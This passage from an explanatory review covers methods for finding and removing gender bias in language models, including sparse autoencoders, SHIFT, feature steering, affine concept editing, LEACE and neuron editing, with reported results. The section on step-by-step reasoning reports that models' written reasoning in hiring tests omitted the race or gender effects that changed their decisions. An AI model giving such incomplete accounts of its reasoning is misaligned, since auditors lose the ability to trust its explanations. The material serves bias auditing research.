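*Localized, unstable, and entangled*, an October 2026 study by Prama, Zimmerman and colleagues, provides the most detailed evidence of instability. It examines "us vs. them" bias, the tendency of language models to complete "We are so" with more positive words than "They are so". The researchers identified the 300 connections most important for this difference in each of four models, then fine-tuned the models and repeated the search.

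After fine-tuning on Shakespeare, GPT-2 small kept 92% of its most important connections for positive statements about "us", but Llama 2 kept 2%. After training to reduce the bias, GPT-2 small kept 98% and Llama 3 kept 0%. Yet Llama 3 kept 84% when the researchers analysed statements about "us" and "them" together. This large difference suggests that the ranking of connections may be unreliable. Repeating the search on the same model with different prompts would show how much of the change was due to fine-tuning.

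The study provides little evidence about gender. Only nine of its 165 identities, such as men, women and non-binary people, are in the gender category, and they account for 36 of the 660 prompts. Prama and colleagues don't report results for these prompts separately, and they measured positive and negative words rather than differences in how models treat men and women. The study is a reason to check whether the locations of gender bias in a model change after fine-tuning, but it doesn't show that they do.

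It is also unclear from these results whether the connections behind a bias overlap with useful functions. Disrupting the 1% of connections in Llama 2 most strongly linked to the bias reduced it by 26%, while disrupting random connections reduced it by 6%. Performance on a test of common sense fell by 64% and 66% respectively, so the damage seems to come from disrupting so many connections at once, whichever ones they are.

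Chandna and colleagues did measure this trade-off for gender. They disrupted the most important connections and tested the models on judging grammar and recognising names of people and places:

| Model | Reduction in gender bias | Loss on grammar | Loss on names |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-2 small | 20–22% | 1–3% | 3% |
| GPT-2 large | 1–3% | 6–10% | 0–1% |
| Llama 2 | 25–29% | 6–7% | 4–6% |

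For GPT-2 large, the intervention reduced grammatical accuracy more than it reduced bias. But the researchers didn't compare the loss in grammatical accuracy with the loss from intervening on random connections, so it could have the same explanation as in the "us vs. them" study. The shared route for pronouns is a more specific reason to expect overlap between grammar and bias.

### Checks before naming a cause

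A successful swap shows that a part can change an answer. Before calling it the cause of a bias, an auditor should run several further checks:

1. **Test the decision under audit.** A head that affects pronouns may have no effect on hiring. For a hiring audit, swap activations between the male and female versions of a résumé and look at the interview decision. The names should split into the same number of tokens, so that the two versions line up.
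2. **Try other replacements.** In the nurse sentence, use "doctor" or a fairly neutral job as well as "man". A part that matters only with "man" may just be handling grammar.
3. **Hold the part fixed.** Change the rest of the input while the part keeps its original value. If most of the gender gap remains, other parts can produce it too.
4. **Compare with random parts.** Use the same number from the same layers, and repeat the draw many times.
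5. **Use new prompts.** Find the parts with one half of the prompts and test them on the other half, then on sentences with a different structure. Report how many parts the searches share and how many they would share by chance.
6. **Look for side effects.** Check general ability, and whether the model still writes "he" after "the man" and "they" for someone the text calls "they".
7. **Test the deployed version.** If the developer or employer has fine-tuned the model, repeat the search on that version.

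## Using sparse autoencoders to find and change gender features

The internal tests described so far check for a bias that the auditor has already named. To find a gender direction, for example, an auditor has to supply pairs such as "woman" and "man". A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, so an auditor with no particular bias in mind can find it hard to discover one by reading a model's neurons one at a time.

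A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites a model's activations as a sum of features, which tend to be easier to interpret than individual neurons. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) asked machine learning researchers to rate how interpretable neurons and features were from 0 to 100. Randomly chosen neurons averaged 33, and randomly chosen features averaged 53. People outside the field might find both harder to interpret.

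### How a sparse autoencoder learns its features

The autoencoder gives each feature in its dictionary a strength *f*, which is zero for most features on any given token. It then rebuilds the activation *x* from the features that remain:

rebuilt *x* = *b* + Σ<sub>*i*</sub> *f*<sub>*i*</sub>*v*<sub>*i*</sub>

Here *v*<sub>*i*</sub> is the direction of feature *i*, with length one, and *b* is a constant. Training adjusts the directions, the constant and the rule for computing the strengths, in order to minimise:

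loss = ‖rebuilt *x* − *x*‖ + *λ* Σ<sub>*i*</sub> |*f*<sub>*i*</sub>|

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the sparsity constraint, which penalises the total strength of the features and so pushes the autoencoder to use only a few at a time. The number *λ* sets the balance between the two.

Marks and colleagues trained autoencoders on Pythia-70M, a language model with 70 million weights, using about two billion tokens of general text. Each of the model's activation vectors has 512 numbers, and each autoencoder has 64 times as many features, or 32,768. In the layer most important to the results below, about 61 features were active for a typical token, and they accounted for 88% of the variation in the activations. The remaining 12% is error that an auditor can't interpret.

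A sparse autoencoder is trained without gender labels, so it learns a gender feature only if that lowers the loss. It may also learn a feature that mixes gender with something else. Suppose the activation for "nurse" is (4, 3), where the first number represents medicine and the second represents women. A "medicine" feature (1, 0) and a "female" feature (0, 1) can reconstruct it with strengths of 4 and 3, which add up to 7. A single "nurse" feature (0.8, 0.6) can reconstruct it with a strength of 5, which gives a lower sparsity penalty. If most nurses in the training text are women, the autoencoder may therefore learn a feature that combines the job with the gender. An auditor who removes only the features labelled "female" would leave that one in place.

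### Where the labels come from

The trained autoencoder's features have no labels. Marks and colleagues labeled them by reading the texts that activated each feature most strongly and checking which words became more or less likely when they removed it. One feature responded to words about women in women's biographies and made "husband" and "née" more likely. Another responded to "nurse" and "RN".

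People can't read texts fast enough to check millions of features, so researchers often have a language model do it. In *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks*, Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2024) had Claude 3.5 Sonnet judge whether features were related to gender. Its agreement with human judgements was 0.44 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, even after the researchers refined the instructions. Agreement about professions was somewhat better, at 0.58.

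A feature's label also depends on the texts used to write it. In *Can SAEs Reveal and Mitigate Racial Biases of LLMs in Healthcare?*, Ahsan and Wallace (2025) found that a feature of Google's Gemma 2 publicly labeled "references to vehicle maintenance and repairs" responded to heart valve replacements in hospital notes. They had another model write new labels from hospital notes, and an auditor of a hiring system would be wise to do the same with résumés.

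### Starting from the decision

With labelled features, an auditor can begin with a decision and ask what influenced it:

1. Estimate how much the decision would change if each feature had a strength of zero.
2. Read the texts that activate the most influential features.
3. Decide which of these features shouldn't affect the decision.

The auditor doesn't have to suspect beforehand that gender plays a role, and might also find features for marital status or women's colleges. The third step still requires a standard for which factors a fair decision may depend on.

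Testing thousands of features separately would take too long. Researchers can instead use gradients, which measure how quickly the result changes when a feature's strength changes slightly:

effect of removing feature *i* ≈ −(gradient for feature *i*) × *f*<sub>*i*</sub>

Marks and colleagues used a slower version that averages the gradient over ten strengths between zero and the actual value, because the simple formula was inaccurate in early layers.

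### Nurses, professors and SHIFT

Marks and colleagues turned this search into SHIFT, a method for correcting classifiers. They tested it on a classifier trained to tell nurses from professors based on short professional biographies. All the professors in the training data were men and all the nurses were women, so the classifier could do equally well by learning either profession or gender.

The classifier was simple and used Pythia-70M's activations, averaged over all the tokens in a biography. The researchers then tested it on equal numbers of biographies of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses.

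Their search found 67 features that influenced the classifier. After reading the associated texts, they judged 55 of the features irrelevant to profession and set those to zero. They kept the feature for "nurse" and "RN" but removed the one that promoted "husband". They then retrained the classifier on the same biased biographies, with the 55 features still set to zero.

| Classifier | Correct profession | Answer matches gender | Correct profession, worst of the four groups |
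| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| 55 features removed | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| 55 features removed, then retrained | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| Trained on balanced biographies instead | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

The second column shows how often the classifier predicted "nurse" for a woman or "professor" for a man. This rate would be 50% if gender made no difference.

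The two columns together give the accuracy for female professors and male nurses, the people who don't fit the pattern in the training data. For them, an answer that is wrong about profession always matches gender, so:

accuracy for female professors and male nurses = correct profession − matches gender + 50%

This was only 24.5% for the original classifier. It rose to 84.5% after the removal and 91.1% after retraining.

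The features the person chose worked at least as well as features chosen using gender labels. When the researchers used labels from the balanced biographies to choose the 55 features that most affected gender, profession accuracy was again 88.5%, but accuracy for the worst group was lower, at 62.9%. Removing 55 neurons chosen with the same labels gave a profession accuracy of only 75.5%. The researchers gave up on choosing neurons by hand because they could interpret almost none of them.

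SHIFT therefore corrected the classifier without any biographies of male nurses or female professors. The result is weaker evidence that someone can discover an unknown bias, because the researchers had put the gender bias into the data and knew what they would find.

### Is the biography task too easy?

A biography of a woman typically contains "she" and "her" many times. If a classifier depends on those words, removing the features that detect them is little different from deleting the words, and deleting words doesn't require an autoencoder. Deleting pronouns and gendered titles from the biased biographies before training also removes most of the bias.

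Karvonen and colleagues tested how much of SHIFT's success came from such features by removing features in only some parts of Pythia-70M:

| Where they removed gender features | Correct profession |
| --- | --- |
| Nowhere | 59% |
| Lookup table and all the layers used | 88% |
| Lookup table only | 86% |
| The layers only | 84% |
| One layer, with a newer type of autoencoder | 90% |

The lookup table ignores context, so its features can only identify individual tokens. Removing those features alone produced almost all of the improvement, which supports the objection. The 84% result shows that lookup-table features aren't necessary, but a feature in a later layer could also be detecting "she".

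The newer autoencoder is a TopK model, which keeps a fixed number of the strongest features for each token instead of penalising their total strength. Its result is useful in practice because an auditor would need one autoencoder instead of many, but the task is no harder.

A better answer to the objection comes from tasks that don't depend on a few words. Karvonen and colleagues used Amazon reviews in which product type was correlated with whether the review was positive. Customers can express satisfaction in many ways, so a short list of words is unlikely to capture it. Removing features again reduced the unwanted signal, this time in Gemma-2-2B, which has about two billion weights.

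This shows that the method can work beyond pronouns, but it isn't evidence about gender. Even on the biographies, the classifiers built on Gemma-2-2B relied mainly on profession. The researchers got a large effect only when they reversed the task and removed profession features so that the classifier would identify gender better.

They also turned SHIFT into an automatic score for comparing autoencoders:

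score = (accuracy after removal − original accuracy) / (accuracy with balanced training − original accuracy)

For the experiment by Marks and colleagues, this gives (88.5 − 61.9) / (93.0 − 61.9), or 0.86. Karvonen and colleagues found that the score generally rose as an autoencoder trained, as it should. But Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, found that the score fell during training when the test removed 500 features, and still fell for two of four autoencoders when it removed only ten. Chanin also built artificial activations with known true features. On these, better autoencoders scored lower when the test removed many features.

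An auditor therefore shouldn't choose an autoencoder by this score. Chanin's findings don't undermine the original experiment, which directly measured the classifier's accuracy on real biographies.

A more convincing gender test would use documents that reveal gender without obvious gender words. For example, the résumés in the PNAS hiring study often still revealed gender after the researchers removed names and pronouns. Removing gender features from a model that scores such résumés would show whether the method works when deleting words doesn't.

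### Steering Claude 3 Sonnet

Researchers can also turn a feature up or down instead of removing it, by adding its direction to the activations while the model runs. This is called steering. Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) reports one of the first systematic tests of whether steering reduces social bias. The company steered 29 of the millions of features it had found in Claude 3 Sonnet, a model from early 2024.

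The researchers first looked for a usable range for the steering factor, which sets how much of a feature's direction they add. They tested values from −20 to 20. Accuracy on a general knowledge test held up fairly well between −5 and 5 and dropped sharply outside that range. They were surprised that the range was the same for all 29 features.

They then measured bias with BBQ, a set of multiple-choice questions about people from different social groups. One feature had the label "gender bias awareness" because it responded to discussions of gender bias. Raising this feature's factor from −5 to 5 increased the gender bias score by 10%. It also increased the age bias score by 13%, although the feature doesn't necessarily respond to texts about age. Anthropic calls this an off-target effect.

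*Appendix to "Evaluating Feature Steering"* (Durmus, 2024) gives an example that may help explain the higher gender score. The researchers asked the model to complete "I asked the nurse a question, and". Without steering, it offered six completions, five with a female nurse and one with a male nurse. At a steering factor of 5, it gave a single completion with "she" and explained that nursing is historically a female-dominated field. At a factor of 12, which is outside the usable range, it wrote about men in elementary teaching instead. The feature seems to make the model bring up gender, which isn't the same as making it treat people equally.

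Turning up either of two other features, "neutrality and impartiality" or "multiple perspectives and balance", tended to lower the bias score in all nine BBQ categories, including gender. At a factor of 5, the "multiple perspectives and balance" feature lowered the age score by 17% and the overall score by about 3%.

Some of this improvement may come from the model declining to choose, as in the earlier tests that allowed "unknown". Declining can be wrong, because some BBQ questions contain the answer. The "neutrality and impartiality" feature slightly reduced accuracy on BBQ, which fits this explanation. The "multiple perspectives and balance" feature left accuracy about the same.

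Both steering features and prompting can have off-target effects. Steering an anti-abortion feature from −5 to 5 increased anti-immigration answers by 21.6%, compared with 3.9% for a feature about immigrants taking jobs. But Durmus found that telling the model to hold certain views on abortion also changed its answers on immigration, with the share of anti-immigration answers ranging from 16% to 51% depending on the instruction. The model had probably learned that these opinions often go together, so any method that changes one may change the other.

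### Why a label doesn't predict an effect

Anthropic chose its features by the texts that activated them, and concluded that those texts don't reliably predict what steering will do. A label based on such texts describes what a feature responds to, but not how later layers use it, including whether they use it to produce a stereotype or to avoid one.

*SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) separately measured how strongly features in Gemma 2 act as input features, which respond to particular words, and as output features, which make particular words more likely. It found that few features did both strongly. Input features were concentrated in early layers and output features in late ones.

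One early feature, for example, responded strongly to the word "primary". Turning it up moderately had no clear effect, and turning it up further made the model write "school" over and over. Turning up a late feature with no such link to its input made the model write coherently about hair.

To find output features, the researchers steered each feature once on a neutral opening, "In my experience,", and looked at the words most closely associated with the feature's direction. For the highest-ranked of these words, they calculated:

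*P* = (1 − rank / vocabulary size) × probability

output score = *P* with steering − *P* without steering

They then used the score to filter features on AxBench, a benchmark for steering methods. The numbers below are for a version of Gemma 2 with nine billion weights, and higher is better:

| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Autoencoder features, AxBench's own result | 0.191 | 0.140 |
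| Autoencoder features, rerun without a filter | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| Autoencoder features with an output score of at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| Written instruction | 1.075 | 1.072 |

Arad and colleagues describe this as a two- to threefold improvement, but they are comparing their results with AxBench's. The filter raised the score by 86% at layer 20 and 21% at layer 31 compared with their own unfiltered run. A written instruction still worked about twice as well.

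The output score can help an auditor skip features that do nothing useful, but the auditor still has to test the decision under audit.

*Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) reports that choosing the features most strongly correlated with a behaviour is not the best way to steer it, partly because an autoencoder can split one concept across several features. In *Look Before You Steer*, Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026) found that the directions of neighbouring features partly predict how much steering a feature needs. In one of their models, Qwen3-8B, these directions predicted only whether a feature would respond at all.

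### A comparison with race in hospital notes

Ahsan and Wallace's study of race in hospital notes is a harder test than the biographies because only 4.3% of the notes stated the patient's race. They trained a classifier to predict race from the features of two Gemma 2 models and examined the feature that most strongly predicted that a patient was Black. It responded to "African American", but also to cocaine use, incarceration and gunshot wounds. The researchers hadn't supplied these associations, so the study is better evidence than SHIFT that features can reveal a bias nobody has specified.

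They next turned the feature up and asked the models whether patients were at risk of becoming belligerent. The share of "yes" answers rose by 51 percentage points in the smaller model and 80 in the larger one. Turning up a feature for white patients changed that share by −1 and 9 points, respectively. None of the models' explanations mentioned race as a reason.

The researchers chose the steering strength partly because it produced many "yes" answers, so the size of the increase is weak evidence about ordinary use. The difference between the two features is more informative.

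Removing the feature worked well on a simple task. The researchers asked for invented case descriptions of patients with a given condition and counted how many of the patients were Black:

| Condition | No change | Instruction to avoid stereotypes | Feature removed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cocaine abuse | 88% | 64% | 46% |
| High blood pressure in pregnancy | 85% | 71% | 52% |
| Uterine fibroids | 99% | 84% | 73% |

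Removing race features had much less effect on realistic tasks, such as judging a patient's risk from a real note or deciding whether to give pain medication. The researchers made matched pairs that differed only in the patient's stated race and removed seven or nine race features, depending on the model. The gap between Black and white patients didn't change in three of the five tests and shrank slightly in the other two. Telling the model to make no assumptions based on race significantly reduced the gap in four of the five tests, though it overcorrected for cocaine abuse.

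Ahsan and Wallace suggest that, in realistic tasks, the models' representation of race is more spread out and mixed with medical concepts. If so, the features labelled "race" would carry only part of the bias, just as the invented "female" feature did not capture the gender information in "nurse". The autoencoders may also have fitted the models imperfectly, because their developers trained them on the base versions of Gemma 2 but the researchers tested the instruction-trained versions.

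The result is a reason to doubt that SHIFT's success with biographies would repeat in a real hiring or medical system. The biography classifier had learned from its training data to depend heavily on gender, whereas the race features had little influence on the clinical answers to begin with. However, the result may not carry over to gender, which often appears in every sentence of a document.

### Later work on gender

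Researchers have since applied sparse autoencoders to gender in other kinds of models. *Interpretable Debiasing of Vision-Language Models for Social Fairness* (2026) trains them on the parts of a model that process images and text. *Model-Agnostic Gender Bias Control for Text-to-Image Generation via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) uses one to control gender bias in image generators. It argues that researchers can find and control the components behind a bias "without impacting unrelated features". Anthropic's results are a good reason to check that claim each time, for example by measuring age bias after changing a gender feature.

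*Retrieval is Enough* (2026) uses feature labels to identify what a model has inferred about a user's gender. A language model reads the labels and is instructed to select only features for strong, explicit signs, such as pronouns, names and titles. This works for guessing a user's gender, but a bias audit needs a wider search. In the hospital notes, a similar filter would have found the "African American" feature but could have missed a separate feature for incarceration.

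## Removing the bias and checking that it is gone

An employer who finds a gender gap in a screening model can reduce it in several ways, and the choice depends largely on access. With black-box access, the employer can only change the prompt. The other remedies in the table need white-box access, so only the developer can apply them to a closed model.

| Remedy | What it requires | What it changes |
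| --- | --- | --- |
| Anti-bias instruction | Control of the prompt | The text the model reads |
| Request for step-by-step reasoning | Control of the prompt | The text the model writes before answering |
| Linear erasure | Many activations labelled by gender | The activations, each time the model runs |
| Affine concept editing | Male and female versions of some prompts | The activations, each time the model runs |
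| Neuron editing | Permission to change the weights | A few of the weights, permanently |

Fine-tuning also changes the weights, but it can leave much of the encoded bias in place, as it did in Llama-3.1-8B.

### Anti-bias instructions in realistic prompts

In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) tested instructions and affine concept editing on the same hiring decisions. They took up to 120 real résumés from IT workers, signaled gender and race with names and pronouns, and asked models whether to interview each candidate.

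Every prompt contained one of four anti-bias instructions, ranging from a brief reminder that discrimination is illegal to a long statement of fairness principles. The simple prompts otherwise contained little more than the résumé. The realistic ones added a company's name and a description of its culture from its careers page. Some also told the model to accept only the top 10% of candidates.

The simple prompts produced small gaps, as in earlier studies of such instructions. The realistic details brought back average gaps of up to 12 points, in favour of Black and female candidates. The largest gap was between Black and White candidates, and the study's main charts show only race. Gender gaps were generally smaller. The next table gives the gender gaps for closed models in percentage points, averaged over the four instructions. Positive numbers mean the model chose women more often.

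| Model | Simple prompt | Meta's details | Meta's details, with reasoning | Meta's details, with reasoning and top-10% rule |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude | 1.1 | 4.9 | −0.2 | 3.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.7 | 2.6 | 1.0 | 7.8 |
| GPT-4o | 3.8 | 6.1 | 3.8 | 7.8 |

The Claude row combines two models, Claude 4 Sonnet in the first two columns and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in the last two.

Karvonen and Marks describe the gaps with simple prompts as near zero. That is fair for most of the models, but GPT-4o favoured women by 3.8 points on average and by 6.8 with one of the instructions. All the published results include an anti-bias instruction, so they don't show how large the gaps would have been without one.

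The gaps also varied a lot with the wording of the instruction. Under the top-10% rule, Gemini favoured women by 2.3 points with one instruction and by 14.0 points with the longest one, which explicitly warns against favouring any group.

It isn't clear why realistic details matter so much. Karvonen and Marks suspected the diversity language in Meta's description, but the gaps stayed about the same when they deleted it. Part of the explanation may be how many candidates a model approves. Mistral Small 24B, an open-weight model in the same study, approved 87% of candidates with the simple prompts and 40% with Meta's details. When a model approves almost everyone, few candidates are close enough to the cutoff for a slight preference to change the decision. An auditor who tests an undemanding vacancy could therefore miss a preference that matters in a competitive one.

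### Step-by-step reasoning

Chain-of-thought prompting asks a model to explain its reasoning before it answers. This might seem to help because the model might decide more carefully, and an auditor could read the reasoning for signs of bias.

In the hiring tests, the models' written reasoning did not reveal their bias. Karvonen and Marks examined the reasoning in conditions where the models' decisions showed a significant race or gender gap. They searched it for keywords and had GPT-4o review it, and found no mention of either as a factor. Most of the prompts asked for only one or two sentences of reasoning, which makes omissions more likely. But Claude 4 Sonnet wrote at length, and its reasoning didn't mention race or gender either, even for the 63 résumés where changing the candidate's identity changed the decision.

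In one example, Claude accepted "Tamika Williams" and rejected "Todd Baker" with the same résumé. It described her government experience as transferable and his as a possible reason to leave him out of the top tier. The names differ in both race and gender, so we can't tell from this example which one mattered. A model's reasoning would be good evidence of bias if it openly favoured a gender, but we can't infer that a model is fair just because its reasoning doesn't mention gender.

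As a remedy, reasoning has mixed results. Pearman, Osborne and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanics of Bias and Reasoning*, gave five open-weight models multiple-choice questions about gender that the text didn't answer, so "unknown" was always correct. They then added "Let's think step by step" and compared the answers. These four results, from four different models, show how much the effect varied:

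| Model | Question set | "Unknown" without reasoning | "Unknown" with reasoning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3 8B | BBQ | 43% | 76% |
| Mistral 7B | BBQ | 64% | 95% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | StereoSet | 82% | 75% |
| QwQ | SocioEconomicQA | 85% | 68% |

QwQ is the only one of the five models that its developer trained specifically for reasoning, so more reasoning doesn't reliably mean less bias.

Pearman and colleagues also trained small classifiers to predict a model's answer from its activations during reasoning. The classifiers mostly succeeded, and they conclude that reasoning does not remove the bias from the activations. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because a model's activations have to contain information about its upcoming answer whether or not that answer is biased.

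The researchers suspect that the models did well on BBQ because they had seen its questions in training. Some models reproduced BBQ text word for word. The models also made openly biased statements only on SocioEconomicQA, the one dataset published after their training data ended. But four of the five models answered "unknown" more often on SocioEconomicQA than on the older StereoSet, so familiarity with the questions can't be the whole explanation.

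### Moving activations to a neutral point

Affine concept editing changes the activations instead of the prompt. Karvonen and Marks applied it in four steps:

1. Run the model on short invented scenarios about decisions such as hiring and credit, in male and female versions, and average the activations for each gender at each layer.
2. Subtract one average from the other, divide each number by its standard deviation, and scale the result to length one. This gives the gender direction *u*.
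3. Find the position of each average along *u*, and take the midpoint *b*.
4. While the model reads a résumé, move every activation to that midpoint:

   new *h* = *h* − (*h* · *u* − *b*)*u*

Suppose the female average is at +3 and the male average at −1. The midpoint is (3 − 1) / 2 = +1. An activation at +3 moves down by 2, one at −1 moves up by 2, and one at +5 moves down by 4. They all end up at +1, so later layers can't read gender from this direction.

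The rest of the activation stays the same. With *u* = (0.6, 0.8), the activation (5, 0) has position along *u* of 0.6 × 5 + 0.8 × 0 = 3. The edit subtracts 2*u*, or (1.2, 1.6), which leaves (3.8, −1.6). Its new position is 0.6 × 3.8 − 0.8 × 1.6 = 1.

Setting every position to zero would remove the difference equally well, but it would also move the two groups' shared centre from +1 to 0, a value the later layers don't normally receive. This problem is larger when both averages are far from zero. If they were at +103 and +99, zeroing would shift every activation by about 100 to remove a difference of 4, while moving to the midpoint would shift each average by only 2.

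In early trials, zeroing worked for Gemma-2 27B and Mistral but left the Gemma-3 models unable to give valid answers. Karvonen and Marks suggest this may be related to Gemma-3's unusually large activations, which is mathematically plausible, but they didn't test it.

The next table shows by how many percentage points each model favoured women before and after the edit. The General Motors prompts also included the top-10% rule. The last column gives the drop in accuracy on MMLU, a general knowledge test.

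| Model | Meta, before | Meta, after | General Motors, before | General Motors, after | Loss on MMLU |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma-2 27B | 0.3 | −0.5 | 3.3 | 0.0 | 0.5 |
| Gemma-3 12B | 2.6 | 0.7 | 3.5 | −1.0 | 3.7 |
| Gemma-3 27B | 2.0 | 1.1 | 1.6 | 0.9 | 1.1 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 6.8 | 2.4 | 3.5 | 0.7 | 0.1 |

After editing, all the average gaps were below 2.5 points. This is a fairly strong result because the researchers found the directions with invented scenarios and tested them on real résumés. Directions based on names also worked when the only sign of race was membership of a college's alumni group. Mistral had favoured candidates linked to historically Black colleges by 7.6 points, and after the edit it favoured the other candidates by 1.0 points. The study did not include an equivalent test for gender, such as one using membership of a women's college alumni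 group.

The averages make the edit look more reliable than it was, because biases in opposite directions partly cancelled out. With Meta's details, the edited Gemma-3 12B favoured women by 5.4 points under one instruction and men by 3.2 points under another. Each figure comes from only about 220 pairs, so some of the variation may be chance.

The edit also changed how many people got an interview. Mistral's interview rate fell from 43% to 34% for women and from 36% to 32% for men. Gemma-3 12B's rose by about 13 points for women and 14 for men. Karvonen and Marks attribute such changes mainly to the correction of bias, but closing a gap of 2.6 points can't explain such a large rise for both genders. Correcting the racial gap of about 10 points as well would still leave most of the rise unexplained. An employer would want to know whether the extra candidates were qualified.

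Removing bias may also make a model lose the ability to recognise gender when it should. Cyberey, Ji and Evans (2025), in *Sensing and Steering Stereotypes*, edited a gender direction in one layer of each of eight models, then asked the models which gender a sentence indicated. Their bias score is the typical difference between the probabilities of "female" and "male". It fell from 0.65 to 0.02 in Mistral-Nemo-12B and from 0.63 to 0.37 in OLMo-2-7B. Half of the dataset still contained its explicit gender words, so a score near zero suggests that Mistral-Nemo could no longer recognise gender even when the sentence stated it.

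### How removal can hide a bias

Researchers first ran into this problem with word embeddings. Bolukbasi and colleagues proposed removing the gender component from words that ought to be neutral, which brings their measured bias to zero. In *Lipstick on a Pig* (2019), Hila Gonen and Yoav Goldberg argued that this hides the bias without removing it. "Nurse" was no longer closer to "she" than to "he", but it was still close to "receptionist" and other stereotypically female jobs, so a program could still sort many words into their old male and female groups.

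Linear erasure aims to remove gender information more thoroughly. An early method, iterative nullspace projection (INLP), trains a linear classifier to predict gender and removes the direction the classifier uses. It then trains another classifier on what remains, and repeats this until the classifiers predict gender no better than chance. Each round can remove useful information along with gender.

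*LEACE* (2023) introduced a method that needs no repetition. It uses labelled examples to calculate an edit that gives men and women the same average activation, and can then apply the edit to new text without labels. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) explains that, among edits of this type, LEACE makes the smallest average squared change to the activations. For two groups, LEACE rescales the activations and then removes at most one direction.

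According to *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (2026), INLP tries to eliminate what a classifier can predict, while LEACE tries to eliminate the covariance between the activations and gender, meaning their tendency to vary together.

Equal averages are a limited guarantee, however. Suppose that 80% of the women in a dataset are nurses and 20% are electricians, with the reverse for men, and that one number in the edited activations has these values:

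| | Women | Men |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nurses | +1 | +4 |
| Electricians | −4 | −1 |
| Overall average | 0 | 0 |

The overall averages match, since 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × (−4) = 0 for women and 0.2 × 4 + 0.8 × (−1) = 0 for men. But a model that screens only nurses could still distinguish the men from the women perfectly. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* therefore distinguishes erasure across a whole dataset from erasure within each category of a task. A hiring audit requires erasure within each category, because employers compare candidates for the same job.

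Language models also combine activations in non-linear ways, so they may be able to use information that a linear classifier can't find. LEACE is difficult to apply directly to language models because, as Karvonen and Marks point out, researchers designed such methods mainly for single summary vectors with many labels, and labels for every token of a text are often unavailable. Affine concept editing needs much less data but lacks LEACE's guarantee.

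### Editing individual neurons

Neuron editing changes the weights, so the correction remains in every copy of the edited model. *Interpreting Arithmetic Mechanism in Large Language Models through Comparative Neuron Analysis* (2024) set 18 neurons to zero and reduced gender differences across 32 professions by 35.7%. The researchers had used the same professions to find the neurons, so the figure may overstate the effect on other professions.

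In *Understanding and Mitigating Gender Bias in LLMs via Interpretable Neuron Editing*, Yu and Ananiadou (2025) describe one such neuron in Llama-7B, which makes words like "herself" and "mother" more likely when its value is positive. Its value was 1.09 when the model completed "The nurse is a" and −0.03 for "The guard is a".

Their search also ranked two neurons in an early layer among the ten most important for gender bias. Setting these two to zero cut reading comprehension scores from 63.5% to 31.5% and arithmetic scores from 51.9% to 7.5%. The neurons were active at the marker that opens every text, before the model had processed any job title, so they had a much more general purpose.

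Yu and Ananiadou therefore excluded neurons that acted at this marker and checked the rest against arithmetic problems before choosing 50 to edit. The table compares their method with fine-tuning and a simpler search in Llama-7B. The StereoSet score combines stereotyping with language ability, and higher is better. WinoGender compares male and female versions of sentences, and lower scores are better.

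| Method | StereoSet | WinoGender difference | Reading | Arithmetic |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No change | 58.5 | 0.95 | 63.5% | 51.9% |
| Their neuron editing | 61.6 | 0.81 | 63.5% | 52.0% |
| Fine-tuning | 65.3 | 0.63 | 55.5% | 54.2% |
| Simpler neuron search | 70.4 | 0.73 | 28.5% | 2.0% |

Their method preserved the model's abilities but reduced bias only modestly. The simpler search had the best StereoSet score but nearly destroyed the model's abilities. In Vicuna-7B, another crude edit cut the WinoGender difference from 1.16 to 0.13, while accuracy on a science test fell from 73% to 23%. A badly damaged model may show little gender preference because it can no longer make sensible predictions, so a bias score is hard to interpret without also testing the model's abilities.

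Few neurons encode only gender. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to superposition, in which a model represents more concepts than it has neurons by storing them as overlapping directions. Editing a direction can therefore be more precise than deleting a neuron.

### Should a model ignore gender or recognise it?

Affine concept editing is meant to make decisions blind to gender. In *Aligned but Blind*, Sun, Mao and colleagues (2025) use experiments about race to argue that blindness can make bias worse. They compared the base version of Llama 3 70B with the aligned version, which Meta had trained further to be helpful and safe. In some prompts, they asked the model directly whether it agreed with a stereotype, such as a link between "black" and "revolver". In others, they asked it to pair "black" and "white" with words such as "wallet" and "revolver".

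| Test | Unbiased result | Base model | Aligned model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Agrees with the stereotype when asked directly | 0% | 49.6% | 8.1% |
| Pairs "black" with the negative word | 50% | 64.1% | 91.4% |

The researchers found that the aligned version of a smaller Llama 3 model represented "black" and "white" in the pairing test more as colours than as races. They suggest that the model therefore didn't activate the safeguards it had learned for questions about race.

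To test this, they fine-tuned the smaller model on 431 examples that treated the ambiguous words as races. Biased pairings fell from 97.3% to 42.4%, and agreement with stereotypes fell too. The share of responses without a clear answer rose from 0.7% to 3.7% when they fine-tuned only the early layers, and to about 17% when they fine-tuned the later layers or all layers.

These results are good evidence that awareness can help with ambiguous words, but weaker evidence about hiring. "Black" can mean a colour, whereas "woman" isn't ambiguous in the same way. Sun and colleagues leave gender to future work. When they used names such as DeShawn and Jake, the aligned model made biased pairings only 38.5% of the time.

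A model can fail to recognise a group and still have information about it. The aligned Llama could still tell "black" from "white", so it could apply a stereotype without treating the words as races. A successful edit would remove that distinction. A partial edit is riskier, because it could weaken a model's recognition of gender while leaving stereotypes about names or hobbies intact.

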